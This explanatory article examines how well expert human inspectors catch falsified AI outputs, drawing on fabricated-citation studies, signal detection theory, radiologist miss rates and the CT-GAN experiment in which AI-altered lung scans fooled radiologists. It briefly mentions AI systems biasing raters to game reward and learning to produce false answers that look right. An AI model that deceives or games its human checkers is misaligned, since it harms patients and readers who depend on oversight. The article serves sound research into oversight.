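# How Well Expert Human Inspection Catches Deceptive Evidence Produced by AI

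## What human inspection is asked to do and how its accuracy is measured

In human inspection of AI output, a qualified person, the *inspector*, examines what an AI system has produced and decides whether to accept it. Many plans for keeping AI systems safe depend on the inspector noticing when an output is *falsified*, meaning that its content is false or tampered with but looks sound. Researchers can measure how often inspectors notice, using methods that are older than AI.

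Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, was very well prepared to catch false citations. He used a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal and, knowing that such tools invent references, checked every citation himself. The text went through several rounds of revision. The journal's editor then queried one reference, which turned out to be a nonexistent paper that the chatbot had inserted. Topaz described the incident to the reporter 林 (2026) in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, an interview about invented citations in biomedicine.

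The episode led him to screen about 2.5 million published biomedical papers. His team found roughly 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 per 10,000 by early 2026. At the time of the screening, journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers. Topaz does not attribute the whole rise to AI, since paper mills and changes in journals' indexing and review practices may also have contributed. He says the new fakes get through because their formatting is correct, the researchers they name are real and well known in the field, and the topic and date fit. Reading such a reference more carefully therefore does not help much, and checking it requires looking the paper up.

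### Why oversight leans on a person's check

Developers rely on human judgement from the training stage onward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, people rate or compare a model's answers, and the model is trained to produce more answers like those rated highly. If raters approve false answers because they look right, the model is trained to produce answers that look right, even if they are false. *Can we trust the judge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a stronger version of this problem, in which an AI system systematically biases its raters' feedback to game the reward.

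People also check systems after training, before a release and during use. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which examines where errors enter the work of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps), cites a survey by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems in 26 domains. Of these, 74% rely primarily on human evaluation, and 68% run for at most ten steps before someone intervenes. Checking takes a lot of human effort, and the amount is hard to predict from a system's accuracy. The paper also cites a result in which two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 points needed 39.2% and 29.6% human review to reach a reliability target of 76%.

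Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including those used in medicine, hiring, credit scoring, education and public administration. This oversight must aim "to prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) explains that overseers should be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its outputs correctly and override or stop it. They should also stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it. According to a summary by the lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg in *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the developer determines the oversight measures, and the organisation that deploys the system must then assign the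 work to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

Current legislation sets no minimum hit rate, the share of falsified outputs that the inspector flags. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* notes more generally that it leaves the criteria for adequate supervision undefined. Langer, Lazar and Baum describe two ways auditors might fill the gap. One is a checklist to confirm that the overseer has been told about automation bias, has received training and has a stop button. The other is an experiment in which overseers monitor a system for a set time and researchers count how many faulty outputs they catch. The checklist is inexpensive, but an organisation could pass it with overseers who catch almost nothing. The experiment measures the right thing, but it takes expertise and money, and its result may not hold in another setting or after the next software update.

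The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, lists flawed assumptions about oversight in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). One is the belief among deployers and affected people that human operators will inevitably detect any anomaly. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence against this belief in medicine. Only 12.5% of the 48 physicians and final-year students in the study reported noticing that an AI tool was failing.

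The difficulty grows as AI systems improve. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let people judge the work of AI systems faster or more capable than themselves. In one such method, debate, AI systems argue against each other and a person decides which is right. That person can still be fooled, so *Can we trust the judge* proposes to model the human judge's errors explicitly, using the theory set out below.

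### Machine-made and untrue are different things

Much research on fakes tests *origin detection*, the ability to tell whether a machine made something. *Falsity detection* is the ability to tell that an output's content is untrue. Machine origin and falsity do not imply each other, since a chatbot can summarise a real paper accurately and a person can invent a citation.

Detecting whether an output came from an AI system doesn't help an inspector who already knows that every output in the queue did, because it would flag all of them. The cues that people use to spot machine writing, such as stock phrases and an even tone, appear in both accurate and false answers, so they don't help to separate the two. Topaz knew that a chatbot had worked on his text, but he had no sign that one of the many references was false.

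*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes a grading experiment with the same structure. Education experts received student work with a deliberately wrong score, which a label attributed to either a person or an AI. The label gave the score's origin, but the experts still had to work out that the score was wrong and whether it was too high or too low.

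An exception is evidence presented as having a particular origin. A news photograph is presented as a camera's record of a real scene, and a CT scan in a patient's file as a scanner's record of that patient's body. If AI generated the image, it is not what it is presented as, and anyone who detects its origin also detects the falsehood. Experiments with deepfakes and synthetic scans are therefore relevant to oversight, but mainly in cases like these. They provide much less evidence about whether a reader will find an invented figure in an AI-written report. Even for images, traces of AI processing don't distinguish tampered scans from genuine ones if the hospital's own software uses AI to sharpen every scan.

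### Signal detection theory

When an inspector looks at outputs one at a time and flags or passes each, a simple score mixes together how well the inspector can tell sound outputs from falsified ones and how readily the inspector flags an output. Judging how good the inspector is requires separating the two, which signal detection theory does. In *Signal Detection Theory* (2026), the psychologist John Wixted traces the theory's central idea to Gustav Fechner, who proposed in 1860 that a sensation, such as how heavy a weight feels, varies at random from one occasion to the next even though the weight stays the same.

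Each output an inspector examines arouses some suspicion. Sound outputs arouse little on average and falsified ones more, but some sound outputs look odd for innocent reasons and some falsified ones look perfectly normal. A plot of how often each level of suspicion occurs would show two overlapping bell curves, with the curve for falsified outputs further to the right. The inspector feels only the suspicion and cannot see which curve an output belongs to, so they can only pick a threshold, flag whatever lies above it and pass the rest.

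That leaves four possible outcomes. A falsified output is a *hit* if it falls above the threshold and a *miss* if it falls below. A sound output is a *false alarm* if it falls above the threshold and a *correct rejection* if it falls below. Only the hit rate and the *false-alarm rate* need to be reported, because the miss rate is one minus the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate is one minus the false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the inspector flags. On this account, errors are judgments rather than guesses, so an inspector who passes an invented reference found it convincing.

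*Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. At 0 the curves coincide and the inspector can only guess. (Clinicians use "sensitivity" for the hit rate, which is a different quantity.) The *criterion*, c, gives the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A positive c means that the inspector needs a lot of suspicion before flagging, and so flags fewer outputs of both kinds. Both follow from the two rates:

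d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area under the curve to its left. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, z(0.16) is about −1 and z(0.98) is about 2.

Wixted gives the example of two people taking a memory test in which half the faces are ones they saw earlier and half are new. The first person recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of the new ones. The second recognises 98% of the old faces but also claims to recognise half of the new ones. Their memories are equally good, since d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2 for the first and 2 − 0 = 2 for the second, even though the first gets 84% of the answers right and the second 74%. The scores differ because the second person says "old" on much weaker evidence, which gives a c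 of −1 rather than the first person's 0. In the same way, two inspectors can be equally good at telling falsified outputs from genuine ones while one raises an alarm on much weaker evidence.

An inspector with a given d′ can trade hits against false alarms by moving the threshold. The *ROC curve* (for "receiver operating characteristic") plots the hit rate available at each false-alarm rate, and the area under it, the *AUC*, sums up the inspector's discrimination across all thresholds. It runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfection. The area also has a concrete meaning. Take one falsified and one sound output at random: the AUC is the probability that the falsified one arouses more suspicion. If both bell curves have the same width, that probability follows directly from d′. The difference between the two levels of suspicion has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so the chance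 that it exceeds zero is

AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. A d′ of 2 gives an AUC of 0.92.

d′ assumes that the two curves are equally wide, which may well be untrue for falsified outputs. If some fakes are crude and others nearly flawless, their curve will be wider than that of the sound outputs. Researchers can avoid the assumption by asking inspectors how confident they are in each judgement and drawing the ROC curve from the answers. Wixted considers the area under that curve the more robust measure for applied work. Small studies have another problem. If an inspector catches all of 25 fakes, d′ can't be computed, because z has no finite value at 0 or 1. A standard correction counts half a miss, which turns 25 out of 25 into a hit rate of 0.98.

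### Why percent correct misleads

Many studies of fakes report only the percentage of judgements that people got right. One can convert this figure to d′ if half the items are fake and the inspector has no bias either way. The hit rate then equals the percentage correct, the false-alarm rate is the remainder, and d′ is twice z of the percentage correct. For 75% correct, d′ is 2 × 0.674, or about 1.35. For 55.5% correct, it is about 0.28, so the curves for real and fake items lie almost on top of each other.

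The table below applies the equal-width formulas. Its last column shows the hit rate the same inspector could reach if false alarms were limited to at most 5% of sound outputs.

| Percent correct (half fakes, no bias) | d′ | AUC | Hit rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 5% |
| 55.5% | 0.28 | 0.58 | 9% |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.64 | 13% |
| 75% | 1.35 | 0.83 | 38% |
| 84% | 1.99 | 0.92 | 63% |
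| 90% | 2.56 | 0.96 | 82% |

A score of 75% sounds respectable, and in a workplace that tolerates few false alarms it means missing more than six fakes in ten.

The conversion depends on how the experimenters ask the question. In some studies, people see a real item and a fake side by side and choose the fake. They don't have to set a threshold, and the percentage correct equals the AUC. A score of 75% then corresponds to a d′ of only 0.95, because comparing two items is easier than judging one alone. Reviewers of AI output normally have no authentic counterpart to compare it with.

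Percent correct is a misleading measure of inspection when fakes are rare. Suppose one output in a thousand is fake. An inspector who flags nothing scores 99.9% but catches no fakes. An inspector with a d′ of 2 and no bias catches 84% of the fakes but scores only 84%, because they also raise about 160 false alarms per thousand outputs. The sensible threshold for flagging an output depends on how rare fakes are and how much harm each kind of error does, but no one can choose it from percent correct alone, because that score combines misses and false alarms.

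The opposite mistake is to test people on fakes alone. An inspector who flags everything then scores 100%, and the results can't distinguish that person from one who can tell fakes from genuine items. Wixted calls testing on a single kind of item "a surprisingly common mistake in the literature". A company could easily make the same mistake if it planted false outputs in its reviewers' queue and counted how many they caught, but didn't check how much sound work they had flagged.

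### Overseers as signal detectors

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose studying AI oversight in these terms. They argue that oversight is effective only if people reliably detect errors, in which they include unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. They therefore recommend that researchers study separately what affects an overseer's sensitivity and what affects the tendency to report an error once there is some evidence of it. They group the possible influences on both into features of the task, the system and the person.

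Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat monitoring as a signal detection task that requires the relevant cues to be available and the overseer to notice them and interpret them correctly. Hidden or late cues, poor interfaces and gaps in training all make good and bad outputs harder to tell apart, so they should lower d′. Prior beliefs and the perceived consequences of an error or an intervention seem more likely to affect c, as do the instructions and incentives that Wixted lists as moving the criterion. Gaube and colleagues also mention productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI outputs. These could plausibly lower d′ by shortening inspections and shift c by making overseers less willing to object.

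The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. A memo warning reviewers about AI errors may lead them to flag more outputs, which will raise the hit rate. But if d′ has not changed, the false-alarm rate rises too, and the reviewers are no better at telling which outputs are false.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, showed that working with AI can shift people's criterion (c) without a significant change in their sensitivity (d′). They gave 290 participants sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present in each. Some participants worked alone. Others received help from an AI that was right 70% of the time, either as a recommendation or as material for exploring the evidence without one. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and the kind of help had no significant overall effect on d′. But every group that saw recommendations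 needed less evidence to declare a theme present than the people working alone, with c lower by 0.19 to 0.34. Exploration without a recommendation produced no significant shift. Participants who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their knowledge made no difference to c, which is some reason to doubt that expertise keeps an inspector's threshold from shifting. The participants were lay people solving word puzzles, and each made ten judgements in training and ten in the test. That is very few for estimating anyone's d′, so the shift in the criterion is better supported than the absence of an effect on sensitivity.

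All of these measures need an answer key that records which outputs were false, and some oversight tasks may not have one. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, imagine a hiring system whose developer defines fairness as a minimum selection rate for minority groups, and ask whether that definition would bind the employer's overseer. If not, flagging the same shortlist could count as a hit under one standard and a false alarm under another. Langer, Baum and Schlicker accept that anyone measuring the detection of unfairness must first choose a standard. Falsified evidence is usually easier to score, because a cited paper either exists or does not, and an experimenter who has added a tumour to a scan knows where it is.

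## Why radiologists miss abnormalities that are visible on the scan

Radiology is the best-studied case of expert inspection for two reasons. First, researchers can find out whether a radiologist missed something, which they cannot do in some oversight tasks. If a radiologist reads a chest X-ray as normal and a biopsy later confirms lung cancer, researchers can check whether the tumour was already visible on the X-ray. Second, radiologists train for years and know that a miss can be fatal, so ignorance and indifference are poor explanations for their errors.

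Researchers don't always know which scans show an abnormality. Doctors rarely take a biopsy when a scan looks normal, so some misses are never discovered. Many studies use a panel of experts instead of a biopsy, and *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* points out that expert opinion then defines what counts as an error.

### Error rates since Garland

The research began in the 1940s with the question of whether small, cheap X-ray films worked as well as large ones for tuberculosis screening. *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis* (Yerushalmy, 1947) describes a trial in which five radiologists and chest specialists independently read four kinds of film from everyone in a veterans' institution. The readers had met beforehand to agree on their terms, but one still flagged 50 of the 1,256 people on the standard large films, while another flagged 100. Two or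 three months later, the readers went through the same films again. On his first reading, one of them had missed 22% of the films that he called positive on his second. Because of these disagreements, Yerushalmy could not rank the kinds of film using any one reader's results. He therefore counted a person as positive only if at least three of the five readers had done so, which left 61 cases.

L. Henry Garland, a California radiologist, brought these results to his profession's attention in 1949 and added to them over the next decade. He found that experienced radiologists missed about 30% of the chest films that showed disease and reported disease on about 2% of the films that did not. They disagreed with their own earlier readings about 20% of the time. A well-known professor of radiology hoped Garland would stop because the work was so bad for morale. Other radiologists tended to reply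 that they would do better in their own practice.

Garland's figures suggest that radiologists are good at telling diseased lungs from healthy ones. A hit rate of 70% with a false-alarm rate of 2% gives a d′ of about 2.6, which is as good as the best row of the table in the previous section. The radiologists missed diseased films largely because they had a high threshold for calling a film abnormal (c of about 0.8). A reader with the same d′ and no bias would catch 90% of the diseased films but would also raise an alarm on 10% of the healthy ones instead of 2%. In a screening programme, where nearly everyone is healthy, those false alarms would send many people for further tests.

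Garland also explained why published error rates differ so much. Suppose 10 films in a set of 100 show disease, and a reader misses three of them and wrongly flags two of the healthy ones. The reader has made errors on 5% of all films but missed 30% of the diseased ones. Modern figures differ in the same way. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* gives an error rate of 33% for films that contain an abnormality and about 4% for the usual clinical mixture of normal and abnormal cases. University of Texas researchers found a mean error rate of 4.4% in six community hospitals, and a review of more than 20,000 examinations by over 250 radiologists found a rate of 3% to 3.5%.

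The error rate for abnormal cases matters for catching falsified outputs because it measures how often radiologists miss an abnormality that is there. The error rate in everyday practice is low mainly because most patients have nothing to find. It also counts only the errors a reviewer noticed, so it leaves out any abnormality that both doctors missed.

The 30% figure is a rough average, and the error rate varies with the task. Studies in academic hospitals have found rates from 13% to 90%, depending on the conditions and on what the researchers counted as an error. Breast screening does better than Garland's chest films. *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening misses 10% to 20% of cancers, a share that has hardly changed since the early 1990s despite substantially better equipment. This suggests much of the problem lies with the reader rather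 than the image.

### From first glance to decision

Radiologists begin a reading with an impression of the whole image. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes a model by Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and colleagues, who pioneered the study of radiologists' eye movements. In their model, an expert looking at a mammogram that shows a cancer is likely to sense that something is off before searching the image to find out what it is. Earlier accounts assumed that search always came first.

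Radiologists have to search a scan because people can see fine detail only near the point where they are looking. The eyes jump three or four times a second, and each pause is called a *fixation*. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, call the area a person can use during a fixation the "useful field of view". Its size depends on the task. For faint lung nodules, which are small round spots that may be early cancers, Kundel and colleagues put its most effective radius at 3.5 degrees of visual angle. In another experiment, observers saw chest films for 300 milliseconds, about the length of one fixation, and detected half as many nodules when the nodule was 5 degrees from where they were looking.

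People have little idea afterwards of where they looked. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which people viewed an everyday scene for three seconds and then clicked on 12 places where they thought they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where somebody else would have looked. The participants weren't reading scans, but radiologists may well have the same difficulty, especially with CT scans, where they scroll through hundreds of slices. An inspector's assurance that they looked everywhere is therefore weak evidence that they did.

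Once a reader fixates on an abnormality, they have to recognise that it deserves attention and then decide whether to report it. Manning, Ethell and Donovan's *Detection or decision errors?* describes this decision much as signal detection theory does, with each reader applying a personal threshold for what is normal.

### Search, recognition and decision errors

Radiologists can miss an abnormality at the search, recognition or decision stage, and researchers can use eye tracking to tell which. In 1978 Kundel, Nodine and Carmody recorded the eye movements of clinicians looking for nodules on chest X-rays. They sorted the misses by whether the clinician had looked at the nodule and for how long.

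| Kind of miss | What the eye tracker records | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|
| Search error | The eyes never rest on the nodule | About 30% |
| Recognition error | The eyes rest on it briefly and move on | About 25% |
| Decision error | The eyes rest on it for a long time or return to it | About 45% |

Researchers set the cutoff between a brief look and a long one by convention. Kundel and Nodine used 600 milliseconds, and later researchers used one second. They reason that a radiologist whose gaze stays on a spot longer than the cutoff has noticed something there, so the failure to report it must be an error of judgement.

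On these figures, clinicians had looked at about 70% of the nodules they missed. Manning and colleagues found a higher share. They gave seven experienced radiologists 120 chest images containing 81 nodules, and the radiologists missed 27% of the nodules. Four of them also did extra readings with eye tracking. In those readings, they had looked at every nodule they missed, for an average of 3.1 seconds. In 65% of these misses, they looked for more than a second. The eye-tracked images contained only 33 nodules, so the absence of search errors may be partly luck.

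Manning and colleagues scored each nodule on its size, edge sharpness and contrast with the background, and found no significant difference between the nodules radiologists missed and those they detected. The researchers accept that a wider range of nodules might have shown a difference. They explain the misses by arguing that nodules and harmless structures in the chest can look too alike to tell apart reliably. If so, a sharper image may not help.

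When the radiologists correctly judged an area to be clear, they did so within a second 80% of the time, so a long look followed by a verdict of "normal" is a warning sign that the reader may have missed something. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* reports that showing readers the places where their gaze had lingered and letting them look again improved overall performance by 16%.

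The gaze-time rule is a crude way to separate recognition errors from decision errors. A reader may look at an abnormality for a long time because they have recognised it or because they can't make out what it is. Kevin Berbaum, a psychologist who studies radiologists, and his colleagues had readers talk through their search. Fewer misses then looked like decision errors than under the gaze-time rule. The finding that readers often look at the abnormalities they miss doesn't depend on the gaze-time cut-off.

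The kinds of error that cause misses depend on the type of image and on how the radiologist searches it. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports relatively few decision errors in lung cancer screening with CT, and almost no search errors in a virtual fly-through of the colon, where most misses were failures of recognition. Search errors made up about 30% of misses among radiologists who kept their eyes on one part of the lung and scrolled quickly through the slices, and 60% among those who looked across each slice and scrolled slowly.

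Another CT experiment, described in the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, measured search and recognition separately. On average, the radiologists directly searched only 26.7% of the lung. Between 86 and 143 of the 157 nodules, depending on the reader, fell within the area around the reader's gaze. Of these, the least successful reader recognised 47 out of 100 and the most successful recognised 103 out of 124. Making inspectors look at more of an AI output would therefore prevent some misses, but many would remain.

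### Satisfaction of search

Finding one abnormality on a scan makes a radiologist more likely to miss another, an effect called *satisfaction of search*. The name comes from an explanation that radiologists proposed in the 1960s, that someone who has found something feels satisfied and stops looking. *Why we still miss breast cancers* illustrates the effect with the case of a 48-year-old woman who had a mammogram after finding a lump in her right breast. The mammogram showed a dense mass, which a biopsy confirmed as cancer. A CT scan to assess its spread then revealed a second tumour, in her left breast, and when doctors returned to the mammogram they could see a sign of it there too.

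A single case can't show that finding one tumour caused a radiologist to miss another, and simple counts can mislead. In a study of bone X-rays with several injuries, readers detected about 78% of first findings but only about 40% of second and third ones. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) explain in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* that such comparisons exaggerate the effect, because people tend to find the easiest target first and the remaining ones would have been harder to find anyway. Berbaum's group avoided this problem in 1990 by showing radiologists the same chest images with and without an artificial nodule. The radiologists still missed more of the original abnormalities when the nodule was present.

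In the early studies on film, an added nodule lowered the hit rate but left false alarms unchanged, so readers had become worse at telling abnormal from normal. A later replication, *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* (2015), had 20 radiologists read 64 digital chest images twice, once with an added nodule and once without. Adamo and colleagues report that both rates tended to fall in the digital replications.

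Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (2017), in *The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography*, found the same pattern in 20 radiologists near the end of a working day. When the images contained an added nodule, the typical hit rate fell from 0.39 to 0.33 and the typical false-alarm rate from 0.10 to 0.05. Calculated from those rates, d′ is about 1.0 without the nodule and 1.2 with it, while c rises from 0.78 to 1.04. The radiologists could still tell abnormal from normal but had become more reluctant to report a second abnormality. Nobody knows why the effect changed between film and digital images. If it now comes mainly from a stricter threshold for reporting, telling readers to report more freely after a first finding should prevent some of the misses but also cause more false alarms.

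Researchers also disagree about whether readers stop searching too soon. Berbaum's group found that radiologists spent as long on chest films with two abnormalities as on films with one, and *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* treats the idea that readers stop early as refuted. Hollingworth and colleagues have since revived it. They hid semi-transparent faces, some easy to see and some faint, in photographs of forests and asked people to find them all under mild time pressure. Each faint face appeared alone for some participants, while for others the same scene also contained an obvious face.

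Sixty people with no medical training found 58.3% of the faint faces when they appeared alone and 48.1% when an obvious face was also present. For 18 radiologists, the figures were 68.5% and 50.0%. The untrained participants searched for 16.5 seconds before giving up when they found nothing, but only 12.8 seconds when they found the obvious face and missed the faint one. Those who searched longer after a first find tended to have a smaller drop in detection. This is good evidence that stopping early contributes to the misses, though the link between individuals' search times and their misses is only a correlation. Stopping early can't be the whole cause in radiology, because eye tracking shows that radiologists have usually looked at the second abnormality before missing it.

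A reviewer who finds one false figure in an AI-written report and sends it back could miss others in the same way, because the reviewer has already done something useful and has less reason to keep looking.

### The gorilla in the lung scan

People can also overlook something obvious because they are looking for something else, a failure psychologists call *inattentional blindness*. In the best-known demonstration, viewers counted the passes in a basketball video, and many missed a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) tried a version of this on radiologists.

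*Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment in which 24 experienced radiologists searched five lung CT scans for nodules. Each scan had 100 to 500 images and an average of about ten nodules. In the last scan, the researchers had added a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, which faded in and out over five images close to a real nodule. Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not report seeing it. They had spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of the 20 had looked straight at it.

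The 83% miss rate is imprecise because it comes from only 24 radiologists, who were each shown one gorilla, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 93%. It also doesn't measure how often radiologists miss disease, because the gorilla was dark, the nodules were bright, and the radiologists had not been asked to look for a gorilla. They may have missed it because they were good at ignoring whatever could not be a nodule. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* identifies five studies of the effect in radiology, some of which used unexpected findings that do matter to a patient, such as a large breast mass.

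The experiment shows that experts can miss something outside their task even when it is large and they look directly at it. This matters for falsified outputs because the inspector often doesn't know what form the falsification will take. For example, a reviewer checking the figures in a report may not notice that an experiment it describes never happened.

### What experience improves

Training changes where people look. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* reports that novices' eyes go to whatever stands out, even if it has no bearing on the diagnosis. In one study, novice pathologists returned to such irrelevant regions nearly three times as often as experts. Experts look at less of the image but are better at choosing where to look. Wu and Wolfe cite a finding that radiologists who searched about a quarter of the lung still took in 75% of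 the nodules.

In a comparison of 17 experts, 17 intermediate readers and 16 novices looking for lung nodules, the experts had the lowest miss rate. The groups also tended to make different kinds of errors: novices made search errors, intermediate readers made recognition errors, and experts made decision errors. Experience seems to teach people where to look and what to notice before it teaches them how to judge ambiguous cases.

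The benefit also varies with the abnormality. *Interpretation of Thoracic Radiography Shows Large Discrepancies* compared doctors of different qualifications reading emergency chest X-rays. For every condition, trainees from other specialties potentially missed more findings than radiology trainees, but the gap was smaller for suspicious nodules. The study counted a finding as potentially missed if at least one fully qualified radiologist reported it and none of the trainees in a group did. Some of these potential misses may therefore have been false alarms by the qualified radiologist.

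Experience doesn't remove satisfaction of search. In the forest experiment, the radiologists' hit rate for faint faces dropped by 18.5 points when an obvious face was present, compared with 10.2 points for the untrained participants. The experiment included so few radiologists that their larger drop may be due to chance. They found more of the faint faces that appeared alone than the untrained participants did, but they also spent longer on each scene, so their training may not be the reason. Data in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* show that radiologists, like people in general, tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

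The evidence is mixed on whether expertise reduces inattentional blindness. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* notes that none of the novices in the lung-scan experiment saw the gorilla, so the four radiologists who did may have had some advantage. Skilled basketball players are also better than novices at spotting the gorilla in the original video. But the paper itself finds that expertise can increase inattentional blindness. These results are compatible if experts are more efficient at ignoring things that seem irrelevant, which helps them unless one of those things matters.

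### A tumour does not try to look normal

The main limit of this evidence is that disease does not adapt to the people looking for it. Some tumours resemble healthy tissue, but only by accident, and they don't become harder to see because radiologists have learned to recognise them. The cues radiologists learn over years of practice therefore stay useful. A falsified output, however, may come from a process that selects for whatever gets past the inspector. A forger can remove the signs that gave away an earlier fake, and a chatbot trained on people's approval can learn to produce false answers that look right. Experience with past fakes may therefore help little in detecting the next one.

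For that reason, experts who judge deliberate fakes by eye alone probably miss more than Garland's 30%. Reviewers may miss a smaller share of other false AI outputs, because many are ordinary mistakes that weren't selected for their ability to deceive, and because a reviewer who doubts a citation can look it up in a minute, whereas a radiologist who doubts a shadow may have to order another test. Measuring the effect of deliberate deception requires giving radiologists scans that someone has altered to fool them.

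## Radiologists tested on scans falsified by AI

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) ran the first such test on complete CT scans. They tested whether an intruder in a hospital's network could add a lung cancer to a patient's scan, or remove one, without the radiologist noticing. With one hospital's permission, they intercepted the scan of a medical dummy on its way from the scanner to the archive. This was easy because the hospital's network sent scans unencrypted.

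The software altered one small cube of a scan at a time. It blanked out the centre of the cube, and a neural network filled the gap with tissue that matched the surroundings. The network for adding cancers was trained on large nodules, and the one for removing them was trained on tissue with only tiny, harmless nodules. The software then added grain to hide the slight blur this left. Everything outside the cube was still the patient's own anatomy, so there was little for a radiologist to notice. Both networks were *generative adversarial networks* (GANs), which train against a second network that tries to tell their images from real ones. This training favours images that pass inspection by a program, rather than by a person.

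### Eighty scans without a warning

Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each diagnosed 80 lung scans, at about ten minutes per scan. They did not know the purpose of the experiment or that the researchers had altered 60 of the scans. The table shows their combined diagnoses.

| Scan | Patient readings | Diagnosed with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, with cancer | 30 | 29 |
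| Genuine, healthy | 30 | 0 |
| Cancer added | 90 | 89 |
| Cancer removed | 90 | 9 |

The radiologists made one mistake in 60 readings of genuine scans, which gives a d′ of about 4 for telling cancer from healthy lung. The cancers were fairly large, with at least one nodule of 10 to 16 mm in each patient. On the altered scans, the radiologists mistook an added cancer for a real one in 89 of 90 readings, and called the patient healthy in 81 of 90 readings where a cancer had been removed. The paper's introduction gives 94% for removals, but the count of patients gives 90%.

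Skill at finding cancer did not protect the three radiologists from being deceived, because a convincing fake nodule has the features that radiologists learn to look for. They said that every patient with an added cancer needed follow-up and that about a third needed immediate surgery or an immediate biopsy. The only oddity any of them mentioned was noise where a cancer had been removed from one scan. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that searching for nodules may have kept the radiologists from noticing other signs of tampering.

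### Twenty scans with a warning

The researchers then explained the attack and gave the same radiologists 20 more scans, five of each kind. This time the radiologists had to identify fake nodules, real nodules and places where a nodule had been removed. Their accuracy was 61% for added nodules and 39% for removed ones.

The readers' score of 61% was slightly below the 63% they would have scored by calling every nodule genuine, since the scans contained 12 genuine nodules and 7 added ones. For removals, the readers identified 2 of 30 (a hit rate of 7%) and reported a removal in 5 of 23 cases where nothing was missing (a false-alarm rate of 22%). These rates give a d′ of about −0.7. With so few cases, the negative d′ is more likely to be the result of guessing than of readers seeing a difference and interpreting it backwards.

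The warning reduced how often added cancers fooled the readers, from almost every time in the first trial to 60% of the time according to the paper's introduction, or 70% according to its results section. One reader had noticed a pattern that showed several of them to be fake. Removals still fooled the readers 87% or 90% of the time, again depending on the section. The readers also had little confidence in their answers, and Mirsky and colleagues think a radiologist this unsure might choose not to report a suspicion.

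A control test shows that at least one of these readers could spot a bad forgery. The researchers gave the radiologist with five years' experience 20 scans with cancer. Ten were genuine, and in the other ten a program had pasted in a nodule cut from another patient's scan. The radiologist caught all ten pasted nodules, which had cut-off airways, mismatched grain and borders that didn't line up, but also called three of the ten genuine cancers fake. If the zero misses are counted as half a miss, d′ is about 2.2 and c is about −0.6. The readers therefore probably did poorly in the main experiment because its forgeries were better. In a clinic, the three false alarms would mean that a radiologist had dismissed the genuine scans of three cancer patients.

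### Why removals are harder to find

Radiologists look closely at every nodule they find, so an added nodule gets an expert's full attention. A removal leaves only a patch of ordinary-looking lung among hundreds of images. To catch it, radiologists would have to examine healthy tissue as carefully as diseased tissue, and they save time by not doing so. Removing a nodule convincingly is probably also easier than adding one, because healthy lung has no edges or attachments that an expert would check.

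A removed cancer is also less likely to be discovered after the reading. A patient with an added cancer goes on to further scans or a biopsy, which may expose the error, while a patient whose scan looks clear goes home. The best evidence of a removal is usually outside the altered scan, such as an earlier scan or symptoms that the altered one doesn't explain. Similarly, a reviewer can check every claim in an AI-written report without learning that it leaves out an unfavourable result.

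The gap between additions and removals doesn't appear in every test. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, used GANs to insert cancerous tissue into normal mammograms and remove it from others. Five radiologists caught, on average, 46% of the insertions and 43% of the removals. One reason may be that a mammogram is a single picture, so the reader has much less healthy tissue to search than in a CT scan. The radiologists also only had to judge whether each picture was real, not make a diagnosis, so they had no reason to concentrate on visible tumours.

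### Five readers of tampered mammograms

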